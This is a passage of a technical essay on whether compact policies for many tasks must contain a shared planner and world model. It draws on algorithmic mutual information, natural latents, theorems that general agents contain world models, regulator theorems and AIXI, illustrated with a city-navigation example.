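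LOVE measures the length of the lists but not the length of the network that carries out the skills, and the argument about planners concerns the network's length. If ten object-collecting skills are equally common, a list of three takes about 10 bits. Giving each of the 2,000 recordings its own skill would take only about 11 bits per recording, but the network would then have to store 2,000 complete routes. LOVE avoids this partly by limiting the number of skills. Jiang and colleagues leave minimizing the network's length to future work.

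Skills of this kind help most where solutions have many action sequences in common. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compares how much experience an agent needs with and without LOVE's skills. In CliffWalking, a simple navigation task with highly compressible solutions, an agent with the skills needed less than a hundred-thousandth as much experience. It needed 64% as much in the sliding-tile 8-puzzle and 73% as much in a small Rubik's cube, whose solutions were much less compressible by the paper's measure. Both puzzles have short rules, and a short search program that contains those rules can solve any solvable position, given enough time. Their solutions could therefore share a planner and a world model while having few action sequences in common. A method that can describe behaviour only as a list of skills cannot express this kind of sharing.

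### Short policies without separate parts

The factoring inequality gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest policy. In the city example, it proves that a policy for all 1,000 destinations can fit in about 42,000 bits, because a map with a search is such a policy, but it does not prove that every policy of that length contains a map and a search.

The table can be shortened in other ways too. If the streets form a regular grid and the junctions are numbered by row and column, the driver can go to the right row and then along it. That rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits and needs no stored map or search. In an irregular city, the tables for two neighbouring destinations will often give the same turn at distant junctions, so a policy could store one table in full and only the differences for the others. This might not bring the total down to 42,000 bits, but the inequality doesn't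 rule that out.

Perhaps the shortest possible policy, at least, would have reusable parts. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), which describes a system that explains what it observes by writing programs, assumes a version of this, that the shortest program provides the most reusable set of basic operations. Kovačič and colleagues are more doubtful, and list as a limitation of their work that compression may not correspond to reuse.

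A shortest program is incompressible, up to a constant, which partly supports the assumption. Suppose that p is the shortest program for a set of policies, and that a much shorter program q prints p. A program that runs q and executes the result would produce the same policies and be only a fixed number of bits longer than q. It would therefore be shorter than p, which is a contradiction. So a shortest program can't contain two copies of a 40,000-bit map, because the reuse rule would give a shorter version.

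But incompressibility also removes most of the signs that would let a reader recognize a part. The program might consist of a small decoder followed by one long string that looks random, with the map and the search appearing only when the program runs. The boundary between the map and the search could also disappear. If the search is adapted to the city, for example by trying its three bridges first, it shares information with the map, and a shortest program would store that information only once.

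In the game Perl Golf, programmers write the shortest possible Perl program for a given task, and Kovačič and colleagues mention that the results are famously incomprehensible. Librarian avoids this by measuring length as the number of bits a language model would need to encode the program, so familiar, well-organized code can score better than code with fewer characters. Four of the paper's authors compared pairs of rewritten programs without knowing the scores, and their preferences agreed with this measure better than with a count of tokens, the small units into which a language model divides text. Where Librarian's output is readable, this is therefore due partly to the human code from which the language model learned and partly to compression.

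## Shared information between tasks does not guarantee a shared component

The fourth step of the argument holds that a compact policy stores each common regularity once, as a component that several tasks use. It is tempting to estimate the size of such a component without looking inside the program, by counting the bits that the tasks' policies have in common. If x and y are two policies written out as strings, their algorithmic mutual information is

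I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It is the number of bits that one joint description saves over two separate ones. It also equals K(x) − K(x|y), the number of bits that y saves someone who has to describe x, apart from an error that grows only with the logarithm of the complexities. The formulas below leave out errors of that size.

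Suppose that p, q and r are independent random strings of n bits, and that policy x is p followed by q, while policy y is p followed by r. Each policy takes 2n bits to describe and the two together take 3n, so they share n bits, which are the string p. If p holds a planner and a map, and q and r hold what is specific to each task, the mutual information equals the size of the shared component.

Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues prove in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings* that the common part of two strings can never be larger than their mutual information. Suppose that a short program can compute z from x, and another can compute it from y. Describing z and then the rest of x takes no more bits than describing x directly, and the same goes for y. Separate descriptions of x and y therefore include z twice, while a joint description needs to include it only once. This saves at least K(z)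 bits, so K(z) ≤ I(x:y). Two policies that both contain the same incompressible planner of 10 million bits must therefore share at least 10 million bits of information. The argument about planners needs the converse, that policies sharing 10 million bits have a common part of that size, but the converse is false.

With t policies, the joint saving is K(x₁) + … + K(xₜ) − K(x₁, …, xₜ). If all the policies contain the same L-bit part and are otherwise independent, the saving is (t − 1)L, as in the reuse rule. But a saving can also arise when no two policies share any information. Let x and y be independent random strings of n bits, and let z have a 0 wherever they agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Each pair is independent, but any two strings determine the third, so all three together take 2n bits instead of 3n. Chernov and colleagues use this triple to show that shared information violates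 the distributive law that regions in a Venn diagram always obey.

### A point on a line

Two strings are enough for a counterexample, which comes from geometry over a finite field. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If the field has 2ⁿ elements, each element takes n bits. Suppose a, b and c are chosen at random from this field, and let d = ac + b. Then a and b specify the line with slope a and intercept b, and c specifies the point (c, d) on that line.

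The line takes 2n bits, for a and b, and the point takes another 2n, for c and d. Together they take only 3n bits, because a program that has a, b and c can calculate d. The line and the point therefore share n bits, as the two overlapping strings did.

No string of n bits is common to both the line and the point. Arithmetic modulo 5, where 7 counts as 2, gives a small example. There are 25 lines of this kind and 25 points, and each line passes through 5 points, which makes 125 pairs of a line and a point on it. A common string would take one of 5 values, so it would divide the lines into, say, 5 groups of 5 and the points likewise, with every line in the same group as all its points. Each group would then contain 25 of the 125 pairs, so every line in a group would pass through every point in it. But two different lines meet in at most one point, so 5 lines and 5 points can form at most 12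 pairs.

The general proof by Chernov and colleagues uses the same fact. Among N lines and N points, at most about N^(3/2) pairs consist of a line and a point on it. Suppose that a string z of m bits is computable from the line and also from the point. Once z is known, about 2^(2n−m) lines and as many points remain possible, and they form at most about 2^(3n−1.5m) pairs. One can therefore describe the actual pair by giving z and the pair's number in a list, which takes

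m + (3n − 1.5m) = 3n − 0.5m bits.

A random pair has no description shorter than 3n bits, so m must be close to zero. If the programs that compute z may use some extra information, the bound becomes

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y)

A million-bit string would need at least 500,000 extra bits in total, so it could hardly count as contained in both the line and the point.

The same example can be expressed as policies for two tasks, each with two actions and 2n situations. The right actions spell out a and b in the first task, and c and d in the second. The two policies share half their information but have no common part. A program of about 3n bits can still handle both tasks by storing a, b and c and calculating d. It reuses a and b, but these make up the whole first policy, and the second policy on its own gives no information about either of them. The program also has to use 3n bits to produce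 the second policy, which contains only 2n.

### How far the two quantities can differ

Some pairs allow even less saving from a shared part than the line and the point. Chernov and colleagues consider all pairs with the same complexities, 2n bits each and 3n together, and ask how much a program can save by storing a common part z and a separate remainder for each policy. With overlapping strings, an n-bit z leaves two remainders of n bits and achieves the full saving. At the other extreme are pairs for which, whatever z is chosen, either z and the remainders together take 4n bits, no less than two separate policies, or one of the policies needs 3n bits to print, as much as both policies contain together.

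The line and the point can fall between these extremes. If the number of elements in the field is a perfect square, there is a string of 1.5n bits that leaves only n bits to specify for the line and n for the point. The total is then 3.5n bits, which is half of the possible saving. Chernov and colleagues did not know whether other fields allow this. The saving from a common part may therefore depend on algebraic details that do not affect K(x), K(y) or K(x,y).

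A larger overlap doesn't guarantee a shared component either. Two random perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces of a 21-dimensional space over a large finite field share about 91% of the information in each subspace, but there is still no common string to extract.

Carefully programming one policy doesn't guarantee that the information it shares with another forms a shared component. Muchnik (1998) proved in *On common information* that every sufficiently complex string x has a partner y of about the same complexity that shares half of x's information but has no common part of that size with it. Any string that carries a given number of bits about x and the same number about y must be about one and a half times that long. If x and y were overlapping strings, a piece of the overlap could carry those bits about both without the extra length. The theorem applies even if x is a tidy program with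 a separate planner and map. It doesn't show that y would be a good policy for any task that people care about, so it rules out a general inference from mutual information to components without showing how often the inference fails in practice.

### Two pupils of one expert

In a more natural example, two policies imitate the same expert. The expert chooses between two actions in each of a million situations, with no pattern to its choices. Each policy copies the expert but makes an independent random error in 5.84% of situations, so the two policies agree 89% of the time. Each policy takes a million bits to describe. Both together take about 1.5 million, a million for one policy and 500,000 to specify where the other differs. The policies therefore share about half their information.

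The pupils' actions have no common part, by a theorem that Gács and Körner proved in 1973 for pairs of random variables observed many times. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes the only case in which a common part can be extracted, where the variables have the form X = (U, Q) and Y = (V, Q), so that both contain the same Q. The pupils' actions have no such Q, because all four combinations of their two actions occur. Grünwald and Vitányi link this to individual strings by showing that the average algorithmic mutual information is close to the mutual information of the random variables that produced the strings.

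*Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) calculates how many extra bits a program needs if it must store a common part. If the pupils overlapped like the strings that both began with p, a program could store one common part of 500,000 bits and a remainder of 500,000 bits for each pupil. For the actual pupils, the paper's bound implies that with a common part of that size, the remainders together need at least 1.11 million bits, for a total of at least 1.61 million.

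A program can still be as short as 1.5 million bits if it stores one pupil in full and a list of corrections for the other. Pressure for a short description would therefore favour a policy with patches over a core with two separate additions. Both designs reuse information, but the patched one produces the policy for one task by correcting the whole policy for another, and no part of it need correspond to a planner or a world model.

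### Mutual information as a secret key

The shared bits do have a concrete meaning. Suppose one person holds x and another holds y. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, prove that the number of shared bits, I(x:y), is the length of the longest secret key the two can agree on over a public channel. Both must know the complexities K(x), K(y) and K(x,y), and they may use randomness.

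In the geometric example, Alice has the line y = ax + b and Bob has the point (c, d) on it. Alice announces the slope a. Bob calculates b = d − ac, so both have b, which is n bits long. An eavesdropper hears only a and learns nothing about b. In arithmetic modulo 5, if Alice's line has slope 2 and intercept 1 and Bob's point is (3, 2), Bob calculates 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which equals 1 modulo 5.

The two people need the conversation to turn their n shared bits into a string they both hold, and it takes about another n bits. Romashchenko and Zimand's general protocol sends about as many bits as the smaller of K(x|y) and K(y|x), which here is n. They prove that if both people use public random bits, any protocol that always sends a fixed fraction less will produce almost no key for some pairs of strings. A single program for both tasks has all the information without any conversation, so it can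 be as short as 3n bits even though the separate policies have no common part.

With three people, the joint saving no longer gives the length of the key. Suppose each holds one of three random points on the same line. Each point takes 2n bits and any two are independent, but the third must lie on the line through the other two, so all three together take only 5n bits, a joint saving of n bits. To agree on a key, each person broadcasts 1.5n bits, which is enough for everyone to work out all three points. They can then extract a key of 5n − 4.5n = 0.5n bits, half the joint saving.

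### When a common part must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which different models of the same data must contain the same information. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Given observations X₁, …, Xₜ, they call a latent Λ natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the observations are independent of one another given Λ.
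- **Redundancy:** each observation alone determines Λ. In the approximate version, at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing any one of them.

Their example is a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of it reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known.

The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Two observations are independent given the mediator, so anything recoverable from each observation must also be recoverable from the mediator. If a natural latent exists, every mediator therefore determines it.

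This provides a sound version of the fourth step, with policies for different tasks as the observations. If a program consists of a common part and separate remainders that have nothing further in common, the common part is a mediator. If the policies also have a natural latent, the common part must contain the latent's information, however the programmer or the training process arranged the rest. For two individual strings, the corresponding conditions hold exactly when a common string z has K(z) = I(x:y), as p did in the first example.

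Wentworth and Lorell point out that X₁ is itself a mediator, because nothing about X₁ can vary once it is known. The same is true of X₂. Another model may therefore use either one as its latent, just as the patched program uses one pupil's whole policy. Information is certain to appear in every mediator only if it is redundant, meaning that it can be recovered from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

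A common cause can therefore satisfy mediation but fail redundancy. The expert accounts for all the agreement between its pupils, so it satisfies mediation. But one pupil's policy leaves about 320,000 bits of the expert's policy undetermined, so redundancy fails. The map of the 1,000-junction city has a similar problem. The routes to a single destination use at most 999 of the 2,000 roads, so we can't infer the other roads from them.

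More tasks can help here. Suppose the expert has 50 pupils, divided into two batches of 25, and each batch chooses its action in every situation by majority vote. The chance that a batch gets even one of the million actions wrong is below one in a thousand, so each batch almost certainly determines the expert's whole policy. The policy is then an approximate natural latent over the two batches, although it was not one over two pupils. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for a thousand rolls of a biased die, because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows.

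The theorem is robust to small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

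Variety among tasks can prevent them from having a natural latent. Mediation requires the latent to contain whatever any two tasks share, and redundancy requires all of it to be recoverable from each task. If chess and shogi share something that driving lacks, the three have no exact natural latent. Batches of tasks can have one if each batch contains many tasks of every kind, but that latent would contain everything that recurs, and neither condition separates its contents into a planner and a world model.

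Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second and the observations are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be approximate in the interesting cases. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on work in this area, describes natural latents as a major foothold for understanding abstraction, but reports that the main focus has shifted to finding the next foothold.

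### Distances between tasks

The same distinction limits how well complexity can measure how closely two tasks are related. An obvious measure of the distance from one task to another is K(y|x), the conditional complexity of the second task's policy y given the first task's policy x. A symmetric version takes the larger of K(y|x) and K(x|y).

These distances depend only on K(x), K(y) and K(x,y), so they are n bits for both the overlapping strings and the line and point, although only the first pair has a common part. As Romashchenko and Zimand note, two pairs can match in all three complexities while only one has common information equal to its mutual information. No formula based only on these three numbers can therefore measure the size of a shared component.

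K is uncomputable, so any practical version has to use a substitute, such as the length of a compressed file, and the choice of compressor matters a lot. A program that looks for repeated passages would find p in both overlapping strings but nothing repeated in (a, b) and (c, d). It would therefore estimate K(y|x) for the line and the point at about 2n bits instead of n. That estimate is less accurate, but it happens to be a better indication of whether the strings have a common part.

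### From a common string to a working part

Even a string that two programs share is not necessarily a component. They might both contain the same million-bit random string in a section that never runs. The string would be easy to extract from either program, and it would satisfy redundancy perfectly, but deleting it would not change any action. A component has to affect what the policy does. The natural test is to alter it, for example by removing one road from a stored map, and see whether the policy's choices change accordingly in every task that should depend on that road.

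A component also needs the interface Wentworth asks for, which lets every task query the same map. Complexity does not measure whether such an interface exists. K(z|x) is small whenever a short program can extract z from x, even if that program would take a billion years to run and z is scattered through x in a form that x never decodes. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) accepts this consequence for a controller and its world. He defines an internal model as positive mutual information between the two, and notes that such a model need not be a working copy of the world's dynamics.

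## What competence at many goals implies about a world model

In the fifth step of the argument, the shared components are a planner and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the world model that depends on a policy's competence and not on its size. If a policy is competent at enough goals, its choices alone reveal how its environment responds to actions.

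In their set-up, the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The policy never randomizes. It receives the exact state as input, and it is goal-conditioned, meaning that it also receives a goal.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain, and the number of goals in the chain is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of operations or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. On every goal of depth n or less, a policy with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.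 If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, a policy with a δ of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

### Goals that work as questions

To estimate P for one transition, Richens and colleagues give the policy a goal with two alternatives. Both require the agent to return to s and take action a, say, ten times. In the first alternative, the agent must start with action a and then land in s′ at most k times. In the second, it must start with another action, b, and land in s′ more than k times. The agent can't influence how often it lands in s′, so the better alternative depends only on P and k, and the policy's first action shows which one it has chosen.

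If P is 0.3, the chance of landing in s′ at most twice in ten attempts is 38%, and the chance of landing there at most three times is 65%. A perfect policy therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. Subtracting a half from the switching point, 3, and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 0.25 for P. With 100 attempts, the switching point is 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

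A less reliable policy can switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With a δ of 0.5, it can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the ten-attempt example, it must switch at 2, 3 or 4. A question with m attempts has depth 2m + 1, and the general bound on the error of the estimate P̂ is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

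When P is 0.3, a perfect policy lets us estimate P to within 0.01 if the policy can handle goals of depth 4,201. A policy with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, gives the same accuracy at depth 42,001. Even a policy that usually fails must therefore contain accurate information about the environment if its goals are long enough. Rare transitions are an exception, because a transition with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not occur in 100 attempts, and a policy can treat it as impossible with little effect on its success rate.

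An agent's policy reveals much less about transition probabilities when its goals must be achieved at the next step. The best policy for such goals only requires knowing which action is most likely to reach the target. In an environment where every action has the same effect, all choices are equally good, so any policy is consistent with any value of P. Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can bound a transition probability from such a policy. The policy can still show, for instance, that action a is at least as likely as action b to reach a certain state, but not how likely either action is to reach it.

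### A test in a small environment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on eleven different amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 10, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 200, the most experienced agents' error was 0.031, and greater depth did not reduce it further, probably because the agents' knowledge was imperfect. For comparison, possible transitions had an average probability of at least 0.2.

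All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. But every agent had an explicit model, which it learned from experience and used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour can reveal a model already known to exist, but it gives no evidence that agents built without a model develop one.

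### A lower bound on the policy's length

The estimation procedure is a fixed program that takes a policy, asks it the questions and prints a model. If π is the policy and M̂ is the printed model, then

K(M̂) ≤ K(π) + K(setting) + c

where the setting consists of the numbers of states and actions, the starting state and the number of attempts, and c is the length of the procedure. The setting usually takes few bits. A general policy therefore can't be much shorter than the model it implies, whatever its design.

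In the city with 1,000 junctions, each exit always leads to the same place, so every P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. One attempt per transition is enough, which requires goals of depth 3. The city's 2,000 roads join its 4,000 exits in pairs, and there are about 2^21,000 ways to pair them. If the layout is random, its shortest description almost certainly takes about 21,000 bits. If the estimation procedure takes 3,000 bits, a driver who is competent at these goals needs a program of at least about 18,000 bits. A compactly coded map with a 3,000-bit search routine would take about 24,000 bits.

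A map plus a search procedure is therefore close to the shortest possible policy for this city. But the lower bound also applies to policies of any other form, and it gets weaker as the environment gets simpler. The rules of chess fit in a few thousand bits, so having to predict what a move does to the board hardly limits how short a chess program can be.

The bound also assumes that the policy must commit with its first action. A policy that can explore before committing could learn the layout as it goes, so its program would only need to encode how to learn it.

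### What "contains" means

A lookup table could meet the competence standard if it stored the right action for every goal, state and stage of progress. The procedure would extract an accurate model from the table, even though the table has no separate part that represents the environment and uses no model to choose actions. So "contain" in the paper's title means that someone can recover the model from the policy's behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents limits what an agent can leave unlearned but doesn't specify how it must be built.

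The five-step argument requires a stored part that the policy consults for many tasks. Shared information need not form such a part, as the example of the line and the point showed. The term "world model" makes it easy to confuse having shared information with having such a part. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term for everything from learned simulators to systems that generate actions and observations together, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

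The recovery procedure can also miss a model that an agent has. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may fall below the competence standard, and the procedure is then not guaranteed to find what the agent knows. If the agent instead acts competently according to a mistaken model, the procedure returns the mistaken model.

Being able to choose the goals matters too. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs an agent that considers only two of its three actions and has a wrong model of their effects, except that the model is exactly right about the one action the agent ever takes. Someone who observes the agent without intervening can't tell how much of its lost reward comes from the narrow search and how much from the wrong model, even if they watch forever and inspect both the model and the decision rule.

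### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Two papers from early 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to policies that randomize, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because each question offers two alternatives, so a policy that tosses a coin to choose its opening move always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet P can't be inferred from its choices. Below the limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For policies that don't randomize, Cifuentes also finds simpler questions for which the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n. In these questions, the agent chooses between landing in s′ r times in a row and missing it q times in a row, which amounts to comparing Pʳ with (1 − P)^q.

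The extension even covers a policy that can't see the state at all, though such an agent may never know where it is. After the opening move, acting at random works as well as any plan, because the goals have no deadline and the agent will eventually take action a in state s as often as the question requires. The agent needs knowledge only for the opening move, and only of P. A policy could therefore answer every question perfectly with a stored list of probabilities and no planner. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

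The goals in this version still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every goal's failure rate with a limit on the average, δ̄, and also allows random policies. For one choice of a free constant in the proof, the average error with m attempts is at most about

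1.73/√m + 1.5 δ̄

plus a term that shrinks as 1/m. More attempts reduce the first term but not the second. With an average failure rate of 2%, the bound never falls below 0.03, because a low average allows complete failure on a few goals. The bound of Richens and colleagues has no such floor.

When the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi has it bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Two histories may end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. A policy whose memory doesn't distinguish them must often bet wrongly after one of them, so a policy with a low failure rate must distinguish them in memory. Simple bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. An agent betting on a hidden coin makes the same choice whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and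 lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

A bet on a future observation is already a prediction, so assuming competence at many such bets comes close to assuming a predictive model. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Under one corollary, on "informational modularity", an agent whose bets fall into separate groups must have a memory that preserves the distinctions each group needs. The corollary doesn't require separate components, since one undivided memory could preserve all of these distinctions.

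### Earlier theorems about regulators

The idea that control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy that preserves its structure. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, so even a regulator that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, proves a broader version in which an observer can interpret a successful regulator as having a model, but the model may be trivial.

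The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formalized for linear systems in 1976, requires a working part inside the controller. To hold a room exactly at a constant temperature, a thermostat needs an integrator, which can generate a constant signal. However, Ruffini explains that this part copies whatever generates the target temperature and the disturbances, and that the principle doesn't require a copy of the room's own dynamics.

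### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

Ruffini restates the idea in terms of description length. A world W and a regulator R are programs that exchange signals for a fixed time. The world outputs x when the regulator is on and y when it is off. Successful regulation makes the output simpler, so Ruffini measures success by the drop in complexity, Δ = K(y) − K(x). With a good thermostat, for example, a room's temperature follows a regular pattern that is easy to describe.

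Many pairs of programs could have produced x. Ruffini gives each pair a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its joint description. After someone has observed x, the pair's probability is 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), up to a constant factor. Two substitutions turn this into a statement about shared information:

- K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M, where M is the mutual information between the world and the regulator.
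- K(W) is at least K(y), up to a constant, because running the world with the regulator off prints y.

Dropping K(R), which only loosens the bound, gives

probability of (W,R) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ)

If Δ is 1,000 bits, any one pair that shares no information has a probability of at most C · 2^(−1,000).

Ruffini then claims that all the pairs with M ≤ Δ − k have a combined probability of at most C′ · 2^(−k). The step from one pair to all of them is invalid because it doesn't account for the number of pairs. If the claim were true, a successful regulator would almost certainly carry nearly Δ bits of information about its world.

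A noisy machine with an off switch is a counterexample to the claimed bound. The machine prints a particular 1,000-bit string y unless it receives a 1, in which case it prints only zeros. The regulator always sends a 1. For almost every y, Δ is close to 1,000 bits, but the regulator is very short and shares almost no information with the machine. Each such pair has a probability of about 2^(−1,000), as the bound for a single pair requires. But each of the 2^1,000 possible strings gives a different machine, so the pairs' combined probability is roughly constant however long the strings are. The claimed bound would make it about 2^(−1,000).

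The bound for a single pair is still valid. It implies that if two pairs have equally complex worlds and equally complex regulators, the pair whose world and regulator share more information is more probable. But a large drop in complexity doesn't by itself show that the regulator has a model of the world.

Ruffini also describes the regulator as acting as if it had an objective and a planner. The objective is to keep K(x) low, and the planner is the rule that turns past signals into the next action. Every deterministic regulator has such a rule, including one that always sends a 1. Ruffini calls the rule's existence tautological and says the regulator need not solve an optimization problem or contain a planning module. A lookup table also has an as-if planner, so this result can't show that a compact policy contains an actual planner.

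## Whether compression favours a shared world model or a shared planner

In the city with 1,000 junctions, the map takes 40,000 bits and the search routine takes 2,000. A single copy of either could serve every destination. The table compares designs for all 1,000 destinations, leaving out the 10 bits that name each destination.

| Design | Bits |
|---|---|
| A separate map and planner for each destination | 42,000,000 |
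| Separate maps, one planner | 40,002,000 |
| One map, separate planners | 2,040,000 |
| One map, one planner | 42,000 |
| A table of turns for each destination | 1,998,000 |

In this city, sharing the map saves twenty times as many bits as sharing the planner. But a policy has to share both to be shorter than the tables, because even with a shared map, each separate 2,000-bit planner is slightly longer than the 1,998-bit table it replaces.

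If the tasks are spread over many cities whose layouts have nothing in common, each city needs its own map, and the planner is the only part they can share. For a hundred cities, the policy takes 4,200,000 bits with a planner for each city and 4,002,000 with one planner for all of them, a saving of 4.7%. The saving stays below 5% however many cities there are, or below 9% if a code that ignores the order of the roads shortens each map to about 21,000 bits. A size limit of 4.2 million bits would therefore leave room for each of the hundred cities to have its own planner. Sharing the planner also only slightly lowers the number of destinations at which a map and a search take fewer bits than the tables, from 22 per city to 21.

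More generally, suppose that there are E environments with unrelated models of M bits each, G goals in each environment, and a planner of P bits. Compared with separate copies for every task,

saving from sharing the models = E(G − 1)M

saving from sharing the planner = (EG − 1)P

Which parts tasks can share depends on what varies between them. If only the goal varies, they can share both the world model and the planner. If each environment has a single goal, sharing models saves nothing, and the tasks can share only the planner.

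Real environments fall between these cases. Zhu defines a generalist agent's objective as an average over environments, such as different homes and offices, and over the tasks within them. Zhu expects the environments to have a good deal in common, including how objects behave and how actions affect them. If all hundred cities followed the same rules for ring roads and one-way streets, a policy could store those rules once and shorten every map. The shared part would then include a general model of cities as well as the planner.

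### Knowledge that serves many goals

One reason to expect compression to favour sharing the world model is that it is larger. Another is that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Wentworth attributes this to the environment's stable constraints, such as the laws of physics or a shortage of time. The same few constraints tend to be the bottleneck for many goals.

For example, a driver can speed up the search for a route by first trying roads that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination. This requires the coordinates of every junction, which take 20,000 bits at 20 bits each. The same coordinates work for all 1,000 destinations but are useless in another city. Adding them to the policy brings the city-specific part to 60,000 bits, while the planner is still only a few thousand bits long.

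However, selecting for short policies would never favour adding the coordinates, because breadth-first search finds the shortest routes without them. The coordinates save computing time but make the policy longer. Such heuristics also depend on the kind of goal. Straight-line distance helps a driver reach a place, but not find the most scenic drive.

Wentworth also describes a general method for producing heuristics, called problem relaxation. The planner ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide its search for a solution to the full one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful estimate of the remaining distance. One relaxation routine could therefore supply heuristics in many environments, which favours a shared planner. Vendrov, who had argued that training does not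 select for inner search, commented on the post that such general methods were a strong argument for expecting systems that resemble A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Another commenter, Leon Lang, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since one must already understand the problem well enough to know what to ignore. If that understanding differs between environments, it belongs with the world model.

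### The planner's wider use

The planner saves fewer bits, but it can be useful in more places. Each leg of a trip uses a different part of the map, but recursion lets one routine plan them all. For a trip with 16 legs, giving each leg its own 2,000-bit planner with fixed endpoints would take 32,000 bits. One planner that accepts any endpoints takes 2,000 bits, plus 20 bits per leg to name the endpoints, for a total of 2,320. If the trip never changes, a list of turns might be even shorter. Recursion therefore favours a shared planner most clearly when the endpoints or roads change.

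Thane Ruthenis, also commenting on Wentworth's post, added that agents in the real world often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. The pressure towards generality is greatest when the whole environment is new. A policy can reuse its planner in a new city, but it must first get a map of that city, because a stored map of another city won't help.

### Building the model at run time

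A policy can also share a procedure for learning models. Suppose a driver arrives in an unknown city and can recognize junctions and turn back at any of them. The driver follows each unexplored road and turns back whenever it leads to a junction already visited. This covers the whole city in 4,000 moves, two for each road. If the code for exploring and recording takes 3,000 bits, adding the search routine brings the program to 5,000 bits. The same program works in all hundred cities, while stored maps of them would take 4 million bits.

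The driver still uses a map, but keeps it in working memory, so it adds nothing to the policy's description length. When environments vary a lot and exploration is safe, compression therefore favours encoding a way to learn world models over encoding the models themselves.

The limiting case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines a general theory of prediction with a general theory of decisions and needs no prior knowledge of its environment (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict what it has seen. Each remaining program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. AIXI then finds the policy with the highest total reward, averaged over the weighted programs, and takes that policy's first action.

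AIXI plans and has a world model, but its description contains only the rule for building that model. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) notes that the whole definition fits on a single line. That line is not a short program, because no program can compute AIXI's actions exactly. At best, a program can keep revising its answer until the answer stops changing, with no way to tell when that has happened. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) constructs a computable version that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l. Its computing time is on the order of t · 2^l. If l is 42,000 bits, the length of the city program, 2^l has more than 12,600 digits.

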